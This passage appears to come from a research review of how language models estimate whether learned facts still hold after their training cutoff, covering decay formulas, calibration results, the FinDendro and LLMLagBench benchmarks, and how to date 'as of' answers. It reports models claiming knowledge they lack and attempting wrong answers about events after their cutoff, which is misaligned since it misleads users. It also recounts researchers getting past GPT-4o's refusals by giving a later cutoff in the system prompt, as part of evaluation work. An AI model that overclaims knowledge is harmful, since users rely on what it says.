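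The regression version predicts a single duration, so it leaves the confidence unchanged if that duration is longer than the gap and sets it to zero otherwise.

The product rule is roughly accurate on SituatedQA, where about 51% of the answers were the same in 2018 and 2021. For the two systems tested, T5 and DPR, it predicts different results. It predicts that T5's accuracy falls from 36.0% to about 18.4%, and the actual figure was 17.4%. For DPR, it predicts 19.4%, and the actual figure was 17.1%.

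If the original confidence already reflected the risk of change, multiplying would count that risk twice. This seems to be a small problem, since a model's uncertainty gives little indication of which answers are out of date. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, a filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the answers that named a past officeholder or owner after a change. The models were more confident in 31% of those answers than in the median correct one.

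### A worked example

The simplest survival function comes from assuming that a fact is equally likely to change on any day. If *τ* is the mean duration, then

*S*(*m*) = exp(−*m*/*τ*).

If people hold a post for 4 years on average, the chance that the same person still holds it 18 months after the cutoff is exp(−1.5/4), or about 69%. If the model was 90% confident in the name at the cutoff, its adjusted confidence is 0.90 × 0.69, or 62%.

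The same calculation gives very different results for a mountain's height and the top song on a weekly chart. The mean durations here are assumed for the example.

| Fact | Assumed mean duration | After 3 months | After 9 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a mountain | 100 years | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Holder of a post | 4 years | 94% | 83% | 69% | 47% |
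| Leader of a weekly chart | 3 weeks | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A rough estimate of the duration is enough for the mountain. Whether the recorded height lasts 50 years or 200, the chance that it still holds after 18 months is between 97% and 99%. A rough estimate is also enough for the chart, because any plausible duration is much shorter than the gap. The estimate matters most when the duration and the gap are similar. If the post's mean duration is 2 years, the chance after 18 months is 47%, and if it is 8 years, the chance is 83%. Errors of several decades in the duration test probably fell on long-lived facts, where they do little harm. An error of two or three years does more harm when the fact lasts only four years.

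### Scheduled changes and start dates

The constant-rate assumption fails when changes follow a schedule. Suppose a mayor serves a four-year term, the model's cutoff is January 2026 and someone asks for the mayor's name in July 2027. If the term began in January 2025, it runs until January 2029 and the model's answer almost certainly still holds. If it began in January 2023, it ended in January 2027, and the answer holds only if the mayor was re-elected. The constant-rate formula gives a 69% chance that the answer still holds in both cases, because the gap since the cutoff is 18 months in each.

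A better model separates unscheduled departures from scheduled ones:

P(still true) = exp(−*m*/*u*) × *r*,

where *u* is the mean time until an unscheduled departure, such as a death or resignation, and *r* is the chance that the incumbent keeps the post at an election within the gap. If there is no election in the gap, *r* is 1. If a term limit bars the incumbent from standing, *r* is 0. With *u* at 50 years and even odds of re-election, the mayor's name is still right with a probability of 97% when no election has intervened and 49% when one has.

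Using this model takes the date on which the current answer began. In general, if a fact is already *a* years old at the cutoff, the chance that it survives the gap is

*S*(*a* + *m*) / *S*(*a*).

If the rate is constant, this ratio equals *S*(*m*), so the age of the fact makes no difference. For a fixed term, the ratio is 0 if the term ends within the gap and 1 otherwise.

Zhang and Choi left out the start date for simplicity, so their formula gives the chance that a fact lasts *m* years from when it became true, rather than *m* years from the cutoff. For example, the host of the most recent Summer Olympics changes every four years. Three years after the cutoff, the answer will have changed unless the last Games took place within the year before the cutoff. If the cutoff falls at a random point in the four-year cycle, the chance of a change is three in four. Yet even with a perfect duration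 prediction, the formula would leave the confidence unchanged, because each answer lasts longer than three years.

Zhang and Choi discuss an error of this kind. The question is when a volcano last erupted in Iceland, and the answer is 2010 in the 2018 set and March 2021 in the later one. The system predicted a duration of 10 years, longer than the three-year gap, so the prediction gave little reason to lower the confidence. Counting 10 years from 2010 would have put the expected change in 2020, before the question was asked. The reference duration of 7 years doesn't fit an answer that began in 2010 but does fit Iceland's 2014 eruption, so the 2018 answer was probably already out of date.

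Other errors occur because the rate at which a fact changes can vary over time. The system predicted that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would stay the same for a year, although the series had ended and the number was final. The title of world's tallest building passes to a new building more often as construction technology improves, so predictions based on its past rate of change can be too long.

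Language models may not be a reliable source of start dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could tell the period in which a past fact was true from periods in which it was not. By the strict standard of getting every comparison right, the best model succeeded on only 6% of the facts. A system that uses a wrong start date to estimate how likely a fact is to still be true can do worse than one that ignores the date.

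Age can be informative even when there is no schedule. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted survival curves to facts using the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter *κ* to the constant-rate formula:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*).

When *κ* is 1, the rate of change is constant and *τ* is the mean duration. When *κ* is above 1, a fact becomes more likely to change as it gets older. When it is below 1, a fact that has lasted a long time becomes less likely to change, which is often called the Lindy effect. For a mean duration of 4 years and a gap of 18 months, the shape makes a large difference:

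| Shape | Chance it still holds if new at the cutoff | Chance it still holds if 4 years old at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| *κ* = 0.5 | 42% | 78% |
| *κ* = 1 | 69% | 69% |
| *κ* = 2 | 90% | 50% |

Karhade fitted these curves to the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and to 1,163 patient records from a simulator, grouping items that behaved alike. The shape parameter was below 1 in every Wikipedia group where items changed and in nine of the ten patient groups. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, at 1.48, because patients receive them in courses of fixed length.

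This is weaker evidence for the Lindy effect than it appears. Pooling facts that each change at their own constant rate produces the same pattern, because the volatile facts drop out early, leaving the stable ones. The Wikipedia data record changes in wording as well as changes in fact. The median lead sentence lasted 43 days, although the facts in it probably lasted much longer. The patient records come from a simulator, so their patterns partly reflect its programming.

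### Did the adjusted confidence improve?

Zhang and Choi used the 2021 answers to test their adjustment on T5, which answers from its weights, and DPR, which takes its answers from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For each system, a separate model trained on the 2018 answers estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The answers were sorted by confidence and divided into ten groups of equal size. ECE is the average, across the groups, of the absolute difference between a group's average confidence and its share of right answers. For example, a group with an average confidence of 60% and 20% right answers has an error of 0.40.

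They compared the two versions of their method with a uniform adjustment, which subtracts the same amount from the confidence in every answer, and with an oracle, which sets the confidence to zero whenever the answer has changed.

| System | Adjustment | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 0.265 | 0.766 |
| T5 | Uniform | 0.180 | 0.757 |
| T5 | Regression | 0.185 | 0.709 |
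| T5 | Classification | 0.131 | 0.765 |
| T5 | Oracle | 0.116 | 0.749 |
| DPR | None | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| DPR | Uniform | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| DPR | Regression | 0.268 | 0.601 |
| DPR | Classification | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| DPR | Oracle | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The classification version cut the calibration error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, slightly less than the 50–60% that Zhang and Choi claim in their introduction. For T5 it came close to the oracle.

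Much of this gain came from lowering confidence in general, as the uniform adjustment achieved 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. Zhang and Choi used the duration model to set the size of the uniform adjustment, so that it removed the same total confidence as the separate adjustments. But a developer with a good estimate of how many answers change in three years could get much of the benefit without predicting how long each fact lasts. Adjusting each question separately was still better on both systems.

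A system can have a low calibration error (ECE) without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones. T5 was right 17.4% of the time in 2021, so reporting 17.4% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE near zero but no way to choose between answers. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, barely changed for T5, from 0.766 to 0.765. It rose from 0.629 to 0.654 for DPR, but only about 55 of DPR's answers were right, so the rise could be due to chance.

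Even a perfect record of which facts have changed is not quite a perfect guide to which answers are wrong. The oracle used such a record, yet it lowered T5's AUROC. Setting a wrong answer's confidence to zero can never make the ranking worse, so some of the answers the oracle set to zero must have been right by the 2021 list, even though the reference answer had changed. T5 may have produced the newer answer in those cases.

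A practical test also had mixed results. Zhang and Choi chose a confidence threshold above which 55% of the answers were right in 2018, then checked the accuracy above the same threshold in 2021. Without any adjustment, accuracy fell to 27.2% for T5 and 22.4% for DPR. The classification version raised T5's accuracy to only 29.3%, slightly less than the uniform adjustment did (30.5%), but it raised DPR's to 43.5%, above the oracle's 38.7%.

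Regression predicted durations slightly better than classification but gave worse calibration. If the gap is three years, a regression prediction of 2.9 years reduces the confidence to zero, while a prediction of 3.1 years leaves it unchanged. Classification adjusts confidence gradually because it spreads probability over several durations. Zhang and Choi also tried setting the confidence to zero when the classifier's average predicted duration was shorter than the gap. They report that this did worse than using the full distribution, which is true for T5. For DPR, however, it lowered the calibration error to 0.177, close to the oracle's 0.172, by cutting confidence far more heavily, and the AUROC was slightly lower.

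All of this evidence comes from one three-year gap and 322 English questions selected because they depend on time. Testing only one gap is a serious limitation because a survival function's main advantage is that it adapts to gaps of any length. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the results show that the method can work but not how much it would help a current chatbot.

### Decay rates in newer systems

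Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied survival estimates to stored or retrieved information. The twelve-class dataset from Piryani and colleagues comes closest to continuing the work on duration prediction. They found that models had more trouble classifying questions whose answers change more often. One could convert the classes into survival probabilities, but accurate probabilities are most needed for these questions, and they are also hardest to estimate there.

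Some systems reduce the confidence assigned to every fact at the same rate as it ages. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents in which confidence in each stored fact halves every 30 days by default. After nine months, a fact keeps about 0.2% of its original confidence, whether it is a mountain's height or a chart position. In Karhade's test of a search through artificial data, the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.274 when the search ignored age and 0.015 when it used one rate for all facts. Rates fitted to different kinds of facts and to individual subjects raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below the score when age was ignored.

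We can estimate a separate rate of change for each kind of fact from past changes. *HALO* (2025) estimates a half-life from how often facts in a database have been updated, and discards facts whose estimated validity falls below a threshold. A half-life is the time it takes for the chance that a fact still holds to fall to 50%. If the rate of change is constant, the half-life is 0.69 times the mean duration, so if people hold a post for 4 years on average, the fact of who holds it has a half-life of about 2.8 years.

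The event a rate describes matters as much as its value. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) estimate when a saved web answer is too old to reuse. They re-downloaded the pages behind thousands of questions after 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days, and fitted a half-life to each class of question. The half-lives ranged from 3 hours for fast-changing subjects to 22 days for timeless ones, such as history and definitions.

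The 22-day half-life describes changes to web pages, including rotating banners and view counters, so it doesn't apply to historical facts. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 of the detected changes, and it judged that only 34.3% affected the answer. Applying the half-life to a chatbot's own knowledge after nine months would mark nearly every timeless fact as outdated.

An old source can also be the right one. In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) gave each retrieved news passage a validity score that decays with age, and tested whether low scores identified wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.556 for the model's own confidence. It flagged 24.6% of the confident wrong answers but 29.4% of all questions, so it caught fewer confident errors than random flags at the same rate would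 have, although Syed and colleagues present the 24.6% as a benefit. They point out that every passage in this test had already been selected as relevant, which limited how much the score could help.

A survival function also leaves out answers that change and later change back. *ERRAND* (2026) describes a method for agents that decide when to recheck stored facts. It uses one rate for a fact becoming false and another for it becoming true again. Suppose a team loses a title after 4 years on average and takes 20 years on average to regain it. After 18 months, the chance that the team holds the title is 70%, compared with 69% from the survival function. After ten years, it is 21% instead of 8%. The difference is small for most chatbots, whose gaps are usually much shorter than ten years.

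An error in the gap can matter more. If a model's estimate of its cutoff is a year too late, it will calculate an 18-month gap as six months. For a fact with a mean duration of 4 years, this raises the calculated chance that the answer still holds from 69% to 88%.

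## Do models know where their knowledge ends?

Some models stop claiming to know things around the date their knowledge ends, but others keep doing so for more than a year past it. The date a model gives when asked for its cutoff can be even further off. Both errors can lead a model to miscalculate the time between its cutoff and the present.

### Four dates

People use the word "cutoff" for at least four dates:

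- the stated cutoff, which the developer gives as the end of the training data or of the model's reliable knowledge;
- the self-reported cutoff, which the model gives when asked;
- the effective cutoff, after which tests show that the model no longer knows facts of a given kind;
- the claim boundary, the last date for which the model claims to know such facts.

Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for its open model Llama 3.3 70B, and the model gives the same date when asked. But in a test on US economic data, its effective cutoff was mid-2021, though it claimed to know such data up to early 2023.

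A model cannot look up any of these dates in its weights, because its training text doesn't come with a record of when collection stopped. The model can repeat a date that the developer taught it or put in the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), or it can produce whatever date its training text makes likely.

### Why the dates differ

One reason is probably that training data covers its last few months thinly. People keep writing about an event for years, so data collected in December 2023 would contain three years of articles about an event from late 2020, but only the first reports of one from November 2023. Models tend to recall facts better when the training text repeats them, so their knowledge should fade over the final months instead of stopping on a single day.

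Newly collected web data also contain a lot of old text. The clearest evidence comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which measured several models' perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. A model has low perplexity on text that resembles its training data, so the month with the lowest average perplexity shows which version of Wikipedia the model matches best.

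RedPajama, an open model from 2023, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched the pages from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, which the developers had published, and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 can include Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites host old copies.

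Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but their filters miss many near-identical pages. Cheng and colleagues found a pair that differed only in spacing. An old version of a page may therefore appear several times, while the official 2023 copy appears once.

Repetition can also keep a model up to date. Models trained on the Pile, an older public dataset, closely matched Wikipedia as of March 2020 because the dataset includes that month's copy three times. A version of one of these models, Pythia, that was trained on deduplicated data lost this close match, and its best-matching date was earlier.

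The best-matching month indicates which period dominates a model's training text. This may help explain why models often give an older answer when they have also learned a newer one. A model's knowledge can extend past that month. RedPajama, for example, could match pages from 2019 best and still answer questions about some events from 2022.

A third reason is that training happens in stages, and the data for each stage can have a different end date. Developers usually begin with a huge collection of text, sometimes continue with a smaller, higher-quality selection, and finish with example conversations and people's ratings of answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stated cutoff may cover only the main text collection, so ratings gathered later can add a little newer information.

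### FinDendro: what models know and what they claim to know

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared what models know with what they claim to know. They built the FinDendro benchmark to check financial backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. A backtest is worthless if the model already knows the outcome, so they mainly looked for knowledge that models deny having. Their results also cover the opposite error, claiming knowledge the model lacks, which is a bigger risk for people who use chatbots.

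The benchmark has 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026:

- 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation, unemployment and exchange rates;
- 540 month-end share prices of large companies;
- 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's target interest rate.

For each fact, one prompt asks only for the value. The model chooses among four numbers spaced about one typical monthly change apart or, for the Federal Reserve, among "raised", "lowered" and "unchanged". Another prompt lists every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so the model's choice shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it. For US inflation in June 2023, the values were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, giving eight options. The accuracy results below come from the value-only prompt.

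Two controls keep models from scoring well without knowing the facts. Repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those out when measuring accuracy. That left 1,007 numerical facts. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged the accuracy for the three outcomes. A model that always chose "unchanged" would then score one third. With all 333 rate outcomes included, the expected score from guessing is

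(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

To find where knowledge ends, they calculated each model's accuracy over two quarters at a time. The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which this accuracy stays above

0.27 + ½ × (*B* − 0.27),

where *B* is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If *B* is 0.67, for example, the threshold is 0.47. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the model claims to know facts at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

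| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Effective cutoff | Claim boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

For GPT-5, all four dates agree to within about a month. Llama 3.3's claims of knowledge extend seven quarters past the point where its accuracy fell to chance, and its stated cutoff is ten quarters past that point. When Qian and colleagues lowered the threshold from one half to one third of the distance above chance, the gap between GPT-4o's effective cutoff and its claim boundary grew from one quarter to six, while the other models' results changed little.

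Agreement on dates does not mean that a model can tell which individual facts it knows. Here are the results by fact, including two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when claiming to know | Right when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
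| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the 1,340 controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. These figures somewhat overstate the gap between what it knew and what it claimed to know. On the controlled facts alone, the paper's breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. Lucky guesses also raised its accuracy. If it guessed at chance whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 67% of the controlled facts. Even after both adjustments, GPT-5 said it did not know many facts that it could identify.

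Some of the remaining difference between how often models claim to know an answer and how often they choose correctly may depend on what counts as knowing. Intel's shares closed at $55.51 in January 2021. GPT-5 said it did not know the price but picked the right one. A person who remembered only that Intel was trading in the mid-fifties could truthfully say the same and still pick correctly. The difference is largest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose correctly 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. For Federal Reserve decisions, where an approximate memory is usually enough, all four larger models claimed to know the answer at rates much closer to their accuracy.

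The two Qwen models had the opposite problem. They claimed knowledge of about 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was not far above chance.

Comparing the last two columns of the table also overstates how informative the models' claims are, because models tend to deny knowing recent facts and are usually wrong about them. Qian and colleagues therefore compared facts from the same period. This reduced the gap in GPT-5's accuracy between facts it claimed to know and facts it denied knowing from 34 percentage points to 18. GPT-4o had the largest gap of the six models, at 39 points, while DeepSeek's was 8.

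The models were better at denying knowledge of facts from after their effective cutoffs. GPT-5 denied knowing practically all of them, GPT-4o 97%, DeepSeek 96% and Llama 78%. This result matters more to chatbot users, because it means three of the four models rarely claimed knowledge they could not have had. But users can't take "I don't know" from GPT-5 as a sign that a fact is too recent, because it also denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts from before its effective cutoff and answered 75% of those correctly.

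### Testing with news instead of economic data

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions about the news to find where models' knowledge ends. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft roughly 8,400 questions from them. They then hand-picked 1,713 questions whose answers were hard to predict, about seven for each week. One question is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death.

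The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the reference. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

To find the cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to divide them into segments with different averages. In outline, it chooses the dividing points that minimize

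Σ cost(segment) + *β* × (number of dividing points),

where the cost measures how far the scores in a segment lie from their average, and *β* is a penalty that prevents unnecessary divisions. The algorithm doesn't assume a single cutoff, so it can also detect partial ones.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
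| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Grok 4's two drops are only six weeks apart, as expected if coverage thins out near the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declines over a much longer period. Its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from separate training stages.

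The dates cast doubt on that explanation. Eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, have their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web may contain less text about the events they cover. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini has the February drop but the larger GPT-4o doesn't, although both have a stated cutoff of October 2023. This would make sense if the later questions were about less widely reported events, which a small model is less likely to remember.

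Self-reported cutoffs tended to be too early. Of the 23 models whose developers state a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date and the other six gave the same date. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Newer models may have learned this date from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online.

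Training a model to state a cutoff is not enough to stop it from making up answers about later events. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, but it declined to answer only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023. It averaged 0.19 out of 2 on those questions, so most of the answers it attempted were wrong. The small Gemma 3 4B gave its cutoff as November 2023, but it declined only 13% of the questions about events after January 2024 and scored 0.14.

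### Why the two tests disagree about Llama

The two benchmarks give very different effective cutoffs for Llama 3.3. Its knowledge of the news remained good until February 2023 and ended that September, more than two years after the mid-2021 cutoff found with FinDendro. Both could be right, since thousands of pages may report a major news event while few mention the average yen exchange rate for a particular month.

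FinDendro's date is also uncertain. There are only about 30 controlled facts per quarter from 2021 on, so each two-quarter average has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The mix of facts also changes in 2021, because Qian and colleagues added many more economic figures and share prices to cover the years in which current models' cutoffs fall. Federal Reserve decisions make up roughly 40% of the controlled facts before 2021 but 10% afterwards. Llama got 32% of the economic figures right, compared with 43% of all controlled facts. Its accuracy might therefore have fallen in 2021 even if its knowledge had not ended then.

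A good way to validate the method would be to test models whose training data are known to end on a specific date. Qian and colleagues tried 11 such models, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022, but all were too small to be useful, scoring between 0.25 and 0.30 both before and after their cutoffs.

FinDendro's exact percentages are unlikely to apply to other subjects. People ask chatbots about officeholders, laws and products more often than about monthly exchange rates, and they rarely supply four possible answers. Models' claims to know an answer also depend on the prompt's wording. An instruction to answer as of a past date almost eliminated GPT-5's claims to know without changing its accuracy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models may express their knowledge differently in free text. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. These limits don't affect the more general finding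 that a model's knowledge and its claims to know can end at different dates.

### When the cutoff works as an instruction

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the information or because it has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date. LLMLagBench cannot fully separate the two, as Pęzik and colleagues recognize. October 2023 could be the date after which GPT-4o was trained to decline. FinDendro's value questions avoid this problem because they offer no option to decline.

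Paleka and colleagues tried to get past GPT-4o's refusals by changing the cutoff it was given. The August 2024 version of the model gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowing of any later events. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023 and asked again. GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November.

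This suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-4o had some knowledge from after its stated cutoff. The meeting was announced on 8 November, but in October the press had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date. They argue that developers state cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that a model has no later knowledge. They recommend that researchers testing forecasting leave a margin of a few months after the stated date.

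An incorrect date in a system prompt may have the opposite effect and make a model deny things it knows. The evidence is a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*. The user dmarkin reported that the 5 March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source and would not confirm later facts. According to dmarkin, OpenAI adds this prompt even when developers write their own. Another user reproduced the behavior and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025. A third got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search.

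If the report is right, GPT-5.4's system prompt gave a knowledge cutoff that was 14 months too early. In early October 2026, the documented cutoff was about 13 months old, and the one in the system prompt was about 27 months old. For a post that people hold for 4 years on average, the constant-rate formula gives a 76% chance that the same person still holds it after 13 months and a 57% chance after 27. A model using the wrong date would add warnings or run searches more often than necessary.

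### Knowing today's date

To calculate the gap, a model also needs today's date, and without it the model may answer as if no time has passed since its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026) reports that OLMo 2, an open model whose main training data end in 2023, gave 2023 as the current year for all ten phrasings of the question after it was trained to follow instructions. When the system prompt gave a different year, a version trained on such prompts stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training. But the prompt hardly affected the year implied by the model's verb tenses, which matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen 3.5 27B, a newer and larger model, always stated the year it was given, but its verb tenses matched that year only 53% of the time. A model may therefore give today's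 date correctly and still describe past events as if they were still to come.

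## What does an "as of" answer claim, and when is it true?

A dated claim is a claim that an answer was correct on a given date, as in "As of January 2026, the coach was Novak." Later events can't make it false, because it is about January 2026. But it is true only if Novak was the coach then, and the easiest date for a model to give is its cutoff. The cutoff describes the training data as a whole, so it may be the wrong date for the model's information about one coach.

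### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2026, and in October 2026 someone asks who coaches a small football club. The latest article in the training data about the club's coach is from January 2023 and names Novak. The model could give at least five kinds of answer.

| Form | Answer | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Undated claim | Novak coaches the club. | Novak is not the coach in October 2026. |
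| Blanket caveat | Novak coaches the club, but my information may be out of date. | The same for the first half. Almost nothing for the second. |
| Dated to the cutoff | As of January 2026, Novak coached the club. | Novak was not the coach in January 2026. |
| Dated to the last evidence | As of January 2023, Novak coached the club. | The article was wrong, or the model misremembers it or its date. |
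| Dated, with volatility and a place to check | As of January 2023, Novak coached the club. Clubs like this change coaches about every two years, so check its website. | The same as above, or coaches there last much longer or shorter, or the website doesn't name the coach. |

The warning in the blanket caveat is about the model, and it holds for any model with a cutoff, whether the question is about the club or about who wrote *Hamlet*. It would be true whatever happened at the club, so it gives the reader no information about the club.

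The other forms differ in how much of Novak's later career they depend on:

| What happened | Undated | Dated to the cutoff | Dated to the last evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak is still the coach in October 2026 | True | True | True |
| Novak left in June 2026 | False | True | True |
| Novak left in 2024 | False | False | True |
| Novak left in 2022, and the article was out of date | False | False | False |

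An older date makes a claim safer but less useful. The person asked who coaches the club now, and a true statement about January 2023 doesn't answer that. The fifth form partly makes up for this by helping the reader judge how old the information is. If coaches last two years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that Novak still has the job 3 years and 9 months after the article is exp(−3.75/2), or about 15%. At those odds, the suggestion to check the website is the most useful part of the answer.

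### When the cutoff is a false date

The claim dated to the cutoff is true only if Novak kept his job for the three years between the article and January 2026. At the same rate of change, the chance that he did is exp(−3/2), or 22%.

The false date also misleads anyone who tries to allow for the passage of time. A reader who believes that Novak was the coach in January 2026 will think the information is nine months old. The same formula gives a 69% chance that he is still there after nine months, compared with 15% when counting from the article's date. The reader would have been better off with no date, since the false one makes old information look recent.

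Most people who read a date next to a fact will take it as the date of the fact. The cutoff label can also be defended as a description of the model's records, much like "according to our files." On this reading, "as of my January 2026 cutoff" means that Novak is the latest name in the data collected up to then, which is true in the example, but the reader can't tell which meaning applies.

Even the weaker claim can be false, because a model may have learned a newer answer than the one it gives. If the training data included a 2025 article naming Novak's successor and the model still answered "Novak", he would not be the latest name in its records.

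An error of three years is realistic, at least for older models. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built the TAQA dataset from Wikipedia tables, with 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model's answers with the correct answers for every year in that period. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. If it had labeled them "as of September 2022", the date would often have been about three years too late. The answers to these questions change unusually often, so the same delay would make fewer labels false on ordinary questions.

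Llama 2 had also learned some newer answers that it didn't give by default. Zhao and colleagues trained it further on questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions it already had some chance of answering correctly. On other questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, even though the prompts didn't mention a year. A cutoff label can therefore be false either because the model has no recent evidence about a fact or because it has the evidence but gives an older answer.

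### How Wikipedia dates its claims

Wikipedia's editors also write statements that will be read months or years later. Under Wikipedia's "As of" guideline, in a copy from May 2024, they should date statements that will soon go out of date, but not use "as of" for historical facts that will not change. They should use the date of the most recent reliable source, or the date the data were collected. An editor who knew only the 2023 article would have to write "as of January 2023", whenever they made the edit.

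The guideline also forbids code that fills in the current year automatically, unless the information updates automatically too. Attaching the same cutoff label to every answer creates the same problem, because the date comes from a general setting and the fact comes from a source with a different date.

One of the guideline's examples seems to contain this kind of error. It gives the population of Toledo, Ohio, as 287,208 "as of the 2020 Census", but that is the 2010 figure. The 2020 census counted 270,871 people. Perhaps an editor updated the year but not the number.

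Editors should also avoid words such as "now", "soon", "currently" and "recently" where they can, so that a statement still makes sense years later. These words are a bigger problem in a chatbot's answer, because the reader takes "currently" to mean the day of the question, but the model may have learned the statement from a page that used the word years earlier.

The guideline suggests "since" as an alternative to "as of", as in "Since May 2024, the head of the congregation has been", followed by a name. This wording makes a stronger claim, because it gives a start date and implies that the person still has the post. A model that wrote "Novak has coached the club since 2021" would be claiming that Novak is the coach now, without saying when that was last known to be true, and would be adding a start date that could also be wrong.

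For predictable changes, Wikipedia has a separate marker that records when a statement will need checking. If a building is expected to be finished in 2034, an editor can set the marker for the end of that year. The "as of" tag can also include a link to a page where an updated version of the statement should appear. Together, the marker and the link provide much of what the fifth form of answer provides.

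Wikipedia's tags sort articles into monthly categories so that volunteers can find and update old statements, while a chatbot's answer usually stays unchanged. Wikipedia editors can also check a source's date, which a model answering from its weights can't do because it has no source to look at.

### Can a model date its evidence for one fact?

Models carry a fairly good signal of when their training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured the year implied by base models' verb tenses, which is the first year for which "is" or "will" is more likely than "was". Across 13 models, this differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average. But this gives one date for the whole model, and the model would need a separate date for its evidence about Novak.

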